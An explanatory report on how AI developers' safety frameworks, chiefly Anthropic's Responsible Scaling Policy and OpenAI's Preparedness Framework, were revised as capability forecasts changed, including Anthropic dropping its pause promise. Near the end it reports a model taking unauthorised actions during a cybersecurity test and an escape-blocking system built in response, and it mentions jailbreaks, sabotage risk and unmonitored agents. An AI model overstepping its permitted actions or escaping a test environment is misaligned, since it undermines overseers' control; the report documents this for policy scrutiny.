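# How AI safety commitments get revised when capability forecasts change

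## What do AI safety commitments promise, and how can a forecast change them?

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will handle models capable of causing catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Most of these promises are part of a safety framework, a policy that lists the severe risks the developer watches for and the measures it will take against them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers write these policies for models that do not exist yet, so they have to guess what future models will be able to do, and when. They often rewrite their promises when those guesses turn out wrong.

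### The if-then commitment

The basic unit of a framework is the if-then commitment: if a model has a specified capability, the developer will hold back release or further development until specified safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through one example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

The capability threshold in the example is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky specifies a person with a college education but no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a better than 10 percent chance of success with the model's help.

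The developer then tests whether a model is near that point. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they produced the weapon, but this is too dangerous to run. Developers mostly use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology and chemistry. If a model does badly on these, it probably can't stand in for an expert adviser. Doing well is much weaker evidence that it can, because a model could answer the questions and still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work.

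The safeguards must reliably stop even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. They must also make it very unlikely that a terrorist group could obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Theft matters because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

If the safeguards are not ready, the developer does not release the model or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, while the model is still some way below the threshold.

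People who disagree about the pace of AI can all sign an if-then promise. Someone who expects the capability next year gets protection soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than running tests. The condition also makes the promise fragile, because signers give up almost nothing while the "if" looks distant but much more once forecasts bring it close. Karnofsky also saw a problem with rivals, and suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that applies if a developer not bound by them is close to building more capable models.

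### From the first frameworks to the Seoul summit

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, set out the general design of these commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In METR's view, a good policy needed limits on capability, protections, evaluations, a planned response if protections lagged behind, and accountability. METR expected developers to amend their policies, and its accountability requirements included a rule that changes should not be rushed or opaque.

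Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023 and included a promise to pause if safety measures fell behind (Anthropic, 2023). The British government was encouraging developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, as it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its own framework on 17 May.

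Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and monitor how close its models were to breaching them. It would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below the threshold. If no mitigation could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government had added further signatories by February 2025.

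This promise is strong, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may define them by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Companies' approaches also "may evolve", in which case they must give the public an update with their reasons. That clause doesn't limit the direction of a change, so a company can weaken its thresholds and still comply with the clause if it explains why.

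### Where forecasts enter

Some of the guesses concern which dangers will arise. OpenAI's 2023 list covered cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, and the company called its estimates of the risk levels speculative. Google DeepMind's list five months later had no persuasion category and left chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons for a later version. Anthropic also had to guess in what order dangers would arise and how far apart. It defined the safeguards for its nearer safety levels in detail and left those for the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what such models would be like. That plan works only if enough time passes between levels.

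Commitments also rest on a guess about how early tests will detect a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The tests were meant to flag a model early enough to leave a safety buffer until the next round. How long such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes a little over nine months. If the pace doubles, to a hundredfold a year, the same increase takes less than five. A security upgrade that needs six months of engineering would then no longer be finished in time, even if the policy hadn't changed. The size of the buffer is also hard to establish. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one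 domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer mentioned in its first policy, and that its techniques could not yet predict buffers with confidence.

Developers also have to guess how long safeguards take to build. OpenAI noted that many safeguards, such as hardened security, need lead time, and it wrote forecasts into its rules by applying its security requirement if the company had reached, or expected to reach, a "high" level of risk. Google DeepMind planned to have its framework working by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to materialise. Anthropic's guess was partly about what governments would do. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, the company said it had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no single company could build (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026,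 it judged that government action had moved slowly.

### What sets off a revision

The most obvious trigger for revising a commitment is a model crossing a capability threshold. In principle, the developer should then apply its framework rather than rewrite it. The pressure to revise comes when the safeguards are not ready, or when the threshold looks poorly chosen now that a real model has reached it. Google DeepMind's first framework left the company a choice if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready. The company would either pause deployment or development, or add further measures such as more precise tests.

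Much more often, so far, a developer's tests can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but don't show that it has. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in these cases as a precaution. The Carnegie Endowment primer warned in 2024 that fully ruling out a dangerous capability would probably never be possible. If so, a rule that requires safeguards whenever a capability can't be ruled out will take effect early, perhaps years before the capability exists, and the developer must then either adopt the safeguards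 or change the standard of proof.

A developer may also revise a commitment because it expects a model to cross a capability threshold soon, even if no test has shown a model close to it. This is the most direct way a forecast can change a commitment, and it can make the commitment stronger or weaker. OpenAI's 2023 wording made an expected crossing a reason to strengthen security sooner. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite weakened some commitments. The company restructured its policy before reaching the higher capability levels because it thought the requirements for those levels might be impossible for one company to meet alone.

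### How a commitment can change

Developers can also change the thresholds themselves. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and it split its threshold for automating AI research into two levels. Rewording a threshold can matter as much as adding one. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that a threshold about AI doubling the pace of progress referred to the pace at which AI capabilities as a whole advance, not to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic presented this as a clarification that left the substance much as it was. But doubling researchers' productivity is easier than doubling the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. For anyone who had read the threshold as being about productivity, the new wording raised it, which means that safeguards apply later.

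A developer can instead leave the threshold alone and change the required response, as Anthropic did when it turned some firm requirements into public goals in version 3.0 of its policy. It can also change what the commitment covers. In May 2025, Anthropic revised a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards has to stop. The old text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's risk categories in 2025, and said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through other policies. Developers also change their testing rules. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late in 2024, and then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse.

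Reinterpretation is the hardest change to see, because a company applies the policy differently without changing its text. In a small example, Anthropic reported in its 2024 review that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment. Vague wording makes reinterpretation easy, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers' policies, found the commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score only 54 percent on the study's scale, which is three times the current median.

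Comparing what the old and new texts require for the same model helps show whether a revision tightens or loosens a commitment. A revision tightens it by requiring more, requiring it earlier, or covering more models. By this standard, the threshold for state programmes tightened the commitment. The insider footnote loosened it, although Anthropic classed that change as minor. The longer test interval also loosened it as written, though Anthropic's defence is reasonable, since a careful test can reveal abilities that a hurried one misses.

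Some revisions weaken one commitment and strengthen another. Version 3.0 made parts of Anthropic's promise less binding, but it also introduced risk reports, published every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. There is no common measure for weighing a weaker duty to protect against a stronger duty to disclose, so counting the two changes separately is more informative than combining them into a single verdict.

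### How forecasts moved in 2026

The forecasts behind these policies shifted sharply at the end of 2026, after a year of smaller changes. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. In April, the group reported in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. As late as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

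*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, reports that all of its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main reason for the update was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. The forecasters take this to mean that AI sped up overall progress 1.7-fold, which they stress is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In August, even the most aggressive version of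 their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent.

That is a capability surprise in the strict sense, a result well outside what the forecasters had planned for. It depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought these very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions. Its methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

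The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For a developer whose safeguards take two or three years to build, a 20 percent chance by 2029 is reason enough to start building them. The gap between 2027 and 2040 matters far more to a developer deciding whether it can keep a promise to stop.

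## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing mainly that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. The promise was already weaker than many readers realised, because a 2024 footnote had made it depend on what competitors did.

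### The promise in 2023

Anthropic's first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The policy required Anthropic to have a level's containment measures, mostly security against theft, in place before training a model at that level, and to have the level's deployment measures in place before anyone used the model.

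In the policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new ..." whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for their level. This commitment was explicit, though some later accounts describe it as implied. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

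Anthropic had a procedure for when a model crossed a warning line in testing. If containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and carry on training. If they were not, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its executives would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

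Anthropic allowed itself one exception. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, it might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In another footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' dangerous models in the baseline for judging its own, because doing so would start a race to the bottom.

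### More discretion in 2024

Anthropic kept its main promise in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024. It committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records that the detailed rules for keeping that promise changed considerably.

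Anthropic loosened the policy by doubling the interval between rounds of tests to six months and removing the sixfold safety buffer, which it had admitted it could not measure with confidence. The policy now required only informal estimates of how much further scaling would add to a model's abilities. Anthropic also loosened the policy by turning the threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would face more tests, and Anthropic would speed up its preparations, but stronger safeguards would no longer follow automatically. Anthropic had concluded that replication at the level it first described did not call for ASL-3.

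Anthropic's new approach to testing is harder to classify as stricter or looser. The company replaced tests specified in advance with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is stricter than waiting for a model to fail a test, because the burden of proof falls on Anthropic, but it also removed a fixed line that outsiders could check.

The most important change for the pause was in a footnote to version 2.0, which Anthropic did not mention in its list of that version's most notable changes. Williams and Freund compared the versions for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and found that the 2023 emergency exception had become much broader. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press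 the US government to regulate the risk. Such a marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards because a rival's weaker ones have already created the danger. In 2023 Anthropic had accepted that reasoning only in an extreme emergency.

By version 2.2, the procedure also included a softer option. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for the company to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels while it finished them.

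### ASL-3 takes effect

In 2023 Anthropic guessed that the ASL-3 requirements might start to apply within a year or two. The company activated them for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, twenty months after its first policy took effect. It had changed the policy twice in the previous eight weeks.

In version 2.1, on 31 March, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. The promise had answered the objection that a company might train a model before anyone had written its safety rules. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This may well be a better way to organise the work, but it also removed an approaching deadline, since the higher levels were still largely undefined.

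Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before the activation. Under this revision, the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a prompt technique that defeats the safeguards across the board, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. But one thief could publish the weights, giving everyone access to an unguarded model. The timing also makes it look as though Anthropic trimmed the standard to what it could meet that month, though the company did not give this as its reason.

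The ASL-3 safeguards were substantial. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for four layers of protection. Access controls would fit the protections to the user, and classifiers would screen prompts and answers in real time. A slower monitoring system would pass suspicious conversations from a cheap model to a stronger one, and a response team would patch newly discovered jailbreaks. For security, more than one person would have to authorise access to the weights, and decoy weights would help expose intruders. In 2026 the company judged that it had implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but it had doubts about the higher levels.

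### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced version 3.0: its thresholds were ambiguous, the American political climate was hostile to regulation, and the higher-level safeguards were difficult to build alone. Ambiguous results were enough to justify precautions for Anthropic's own models, but not to persuade other companies or governments to act. On the safeguards, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes RAND's highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining its own higher levels loosely, but it said this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy.

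In the policy, Anthropic presented the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but said it looked likely enough to prepare for. It dropped the promise based on a forecast, before it had ever had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

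Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic was facing this problem by February 2026. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, it said that it could rule out an AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 only by relying on increasingly subjective judgements.

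Competition is the strongest of these reasons. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to improve the tests, or to apply safeguards early, as Anthropic had been doing, but they don't by themselves favour giving up the pause. The RAND quotation concerns SL5, while the next standard in Anthropic's own policy corresponded to SL4, one level lower. Anthropic also overstated how unconditional its old promise had been, writing that the previous policy bound it "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The 2024 footnote had already let it take rivals into account. The rewrite mostly changed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals' safeguards lagged, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

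### What replaced the pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits only to the measures in the middle column below.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
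| Helping expert-backed teams to make novel weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with SL4 security |
| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
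| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and reports with outside review | Protection against top-tier states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic loosened its security commitments the most. It used to require itself to meet SL4, which is meant to stop states from stealing model weights, at higher capability levels, but now only recommends it to the industry. The recommendations are in some ways stricter than anything Anthropic had promised before. Under them, a developer at the level of automated research should be able to stop even its own chief executive from misusing a model. Only nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers.

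Anthropic also stopped specifying controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. It acknowledges that developers will disagree about what counts as strong and wants third parties to decide, though none has the authority to do so yet.

Anthropic also changed which risks the policy covers. It added sabotage by AI systems, which tightened the policy. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations, which it had listed only as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals. The protections already in force stayed in place, at least on paper.

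### When competitors decide whether Anthropic stops

Appendix A still contains a promise to delay, but it depends on how other companies behave. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automating AI research, and only in two situations.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise, it will make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted at comparable cost, but will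 not necessarily delay anything meanwhile.

There is a large gap between the two situations. Suppose three companies are close to such a model and one of them has poor safeguards. Anthropic would have no duty to wait, because it is not clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. People who favour a pause worry about roughly this kind of race, and one careless company is enough to produce it. The scenarios also depend on evidence that Anthropic may not have, since competitors rarely reveal what their unreleased models can do. The company admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement.

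### The Roadmap and risk reports

Anthropic hoped that publicity would partly replace the old requirements. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that it calls ambitious but achievable. One goal was to develop automated attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do. Another was to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

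The goals are not binding. Anthropic will grade its progress publicly, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to meet it. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two goals by launching "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The first goal was easy to meet because it only required launching projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

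Risk reports are the more demanding innovation. Developers usually publish a system card for each new model, covering its abilities and test results. In a risk report, Anthropic must combine the capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards into a judgement of the overall risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. The reports cover all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), builds its case on sabotage from numbered claims, starting with the company's experience of earlier models and the incentives that training creates, then adding its alignment tests.

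The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic wants to proceed largely because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation. The report needs approval from Anthropic's board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic could therefore publish a report that the risk is high and still proceed.

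External review was mandatory only for reports that both covered a highly capable model and contained significant redactions. Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required such a review. In a review, the reviewers see a nearly complete text and have 30 days to comment. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish what they like except confidential details. About once a year, a third party is also to check whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound.

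An early trial suggests that outside review can be effective. Anthropic gave METR non-public material so that it could assess one section of the February report, which argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published its original review and an updated one in May, and expected Anthropic to amend the public report. But the policy does not require Anthropic to act on a reviewer's criticism.

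### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. Version 3.1, on 2 April, mostly clarified the existing text. Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold and added that it remained free to pause even when Appendix A did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains fuller wording, that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases. The addition does not oblige Anthropic to pause, so it makes the policy neither stricter nor looser.

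Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over external review. The Trust can now request a review of all or part of a risk report, whether or not the model is highly capable. It also receives regular briefings and approves the choice of reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it on that choice. These powers are real but limited, because a review that the Trust requests may stay private and the board still only has to consult the Trust when approving changes to the policy.

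The change in version 3.3, on 26 May, is harder to judge, because Anthropic moved two parts of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covered a model that could "significantly help" a team, such as a moderately resourced one with expert backing, with a weapon capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, which makes the threshold stricter on Anthropic. But the model must now be able to substitute for scarce human expertise. It must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs to take a weapon from design to deployment, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

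A model that makes such a team much faster but still leaves it needing the specialist would have met the old threshold if the weapon were terrible enough, but it does not meet the new one. Since AI systems usually become helpful before they can replace an expert, the new wording probably applies later for most of the models that matter, and on balance it loosens the threshold. However, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the AI models of 2023, so a new model cannot fall below the threshold merely because its predecessors were already useful. Much less now depends on the threshold. A model that crosses it triggers advice to policymakers and wider use of ASL-3-strength protections, while SL4 security remains a recommendation.

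Anthropic also rewrote its rules for reporting on individual models between risk reports. Version 3.0 had given it 30 days to publish a risk discussion after determining that an internal model posed significantly greater risks than its public ones. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the company had not met this requirement for its Claude Mythos model. The post added that an earlier release to a small group of customers might have counted as public deployment, which would have triggered the requirement immediately. The revised rule is looser because it covers fewer cases. It applies to an internal model only if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of every model Anthropic has already publicly analysed. The changelog gives no reason for the change.

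In version 3.4, on 8 July, Anthropic made several smaller changes besides rewording its AI research threshold again:

- It must give the fully unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received it. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. This loosens an internal check, since employees who see the full text can object if the public version hides too much.
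- A report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. This loosens the timing a little, though Anthropic expects more thorough reports as a result.
- It must disclose each redaction in the public version, which tightens the policy, though Anthropic had already done this in its previous report.
- It may divide an external review among several reviewers, so no single one has to see the whole case.

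Version 3.4 was still the policy to which Anthropic linked in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its 186-page second risk report on 14 August. The report covered the period to 15 July, so it came out at the end of the 30 days that version 3.4 allowed. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the risk report.

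The statement was conditional, and it meant less than it would have in 2023. Under the first RSP, a finding that no pause was required would have meant that Anthropic either had the necessary safeguards ready or had models that did not need them. By August 2026, the policy required a delay only in the two situations in Appendix A. Anthropic was judging the risk itself, and a month earlier it could have judged the risk to be higher without having to pause.

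Two of the four risk ratings had worsened, though neither rose above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused reading of Anthropic's report. The risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that it does not plan to release, which it could have left out under a policy limited to public models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists further admissions about how the company had trained and run its models, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

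The most damaging disclosure was a gap in ASL-3, the safeguard that Anthropic had held up as proof that its policy worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap began the month Anthropic activated ASL-3 and was still open when the company published version 3.0, in which it promised to maintain those protections and improve them where it could. The new reporting rules did reveal the failure, but only after it had ended.

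Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had in fact paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Anthropic built a system to block attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

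If the pause began soon after the incidents, it was probably under way when Anthropic said that no pause was required. The statement and the pause are compatible because the company had kept the freedom to stop whenever it chose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses at both companies but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

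## What did OpenAI change in 2025, before any model reached its highest threshold?

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, ten months before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. No OpenAI model had yet reached a level at which the old rules would have blocked its release, but the company expected one to do so soon. Version 2 describes in much more detail how the company will make such models safe. It also shortens the list of dangers that can hold up a release and drops several checks on the company's judgement.

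### From risk grades to safeguards

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It ran the same tests on the model without safeguards and then with them, giving two grades in each category. It could release the model only if the grades with safeguards were Medium or lower.

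OpenAI (2025) restated this rule on 7 February, in an update on its commitments for the Paris AI summit. Later that month, its web research agent scored Medium in all four categories, according to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025). The rule would have affected the agent if it had scored one level higher in any category.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. That is fair, since OpenAI could release models at either level. But outsiders had been able to see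 from a rise from Low to Medium that a model was getting closer to High, so removing those levels slightly reduced disclosure.

OpenAI may now release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is a smaller change than *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) suggested when it reported a clear break from the company's previous refusal to release anything above medium risk. The old limit applied to the second grade, which measured risk after safeguards, so a model that was High without them could already be released if they brought it down to Medium. The beta suggested that limiting access to trusted users might be enough to do this.

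The bigger change is in how OpenAI judges safeguards. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will refuse most test questions, so it gets a low second grade even if a jailbreak would extract the answers. OpenAI now calls this grading method flawed. Under version 2, it lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, chooses safeguards against each, decides how to measure whether they work, and writes up the results in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

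This change requires OpenAI to produce better evidence but removes the fixed pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on LessWrong, praised the clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. The reviewer's main complaint was that OpenAI never says how confident it must be. "Sufficiently minimize" would be a sensible requirement for any dangerous model, however dangerous, so it does little to specify what a High model needs.

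OpenAI also changed its High thresholds. In biology, a model now counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date makes the threshold stricter, because a new model can't stay below it merely by being little better than the last one. But the beta had also counted a model as High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Version 2 covers that only at the Critical level, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. The reviewer also pointed out that it's unclear from the wording whether the model must enable nearly all novices or one in ten thousand.

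In cybersecurity, the beta's High level required a model to develop valuable exploits against hardened targets on its own, or to carry out a whole attack from a detailed plan. Version 2 refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, a threshold that seems somewhat easier to reach. The reviewer still worried that AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it could do their work for them.

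### Five criteria for a dangerous capability

OpenAI tests for a capability before each major release, and prepares safeguards against it, only if the capability is a Tracked Category. In version 2 the risk must meet five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
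- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale in OpenAI's definition.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Three categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which OpenAI separated from the old autonomy category. Some of the others became Research Categories, for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests. These have no High or Critical thresholds, so on their own they can't block a release.

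OpenAI did not make persuasion even a Research Category. It said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers need a society-wide response. It would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. This change clearly loosened the framework, because most of these measures work after release, whereas in the beta's first worked example OpenAI held up a model's release over a High score in persuasion.

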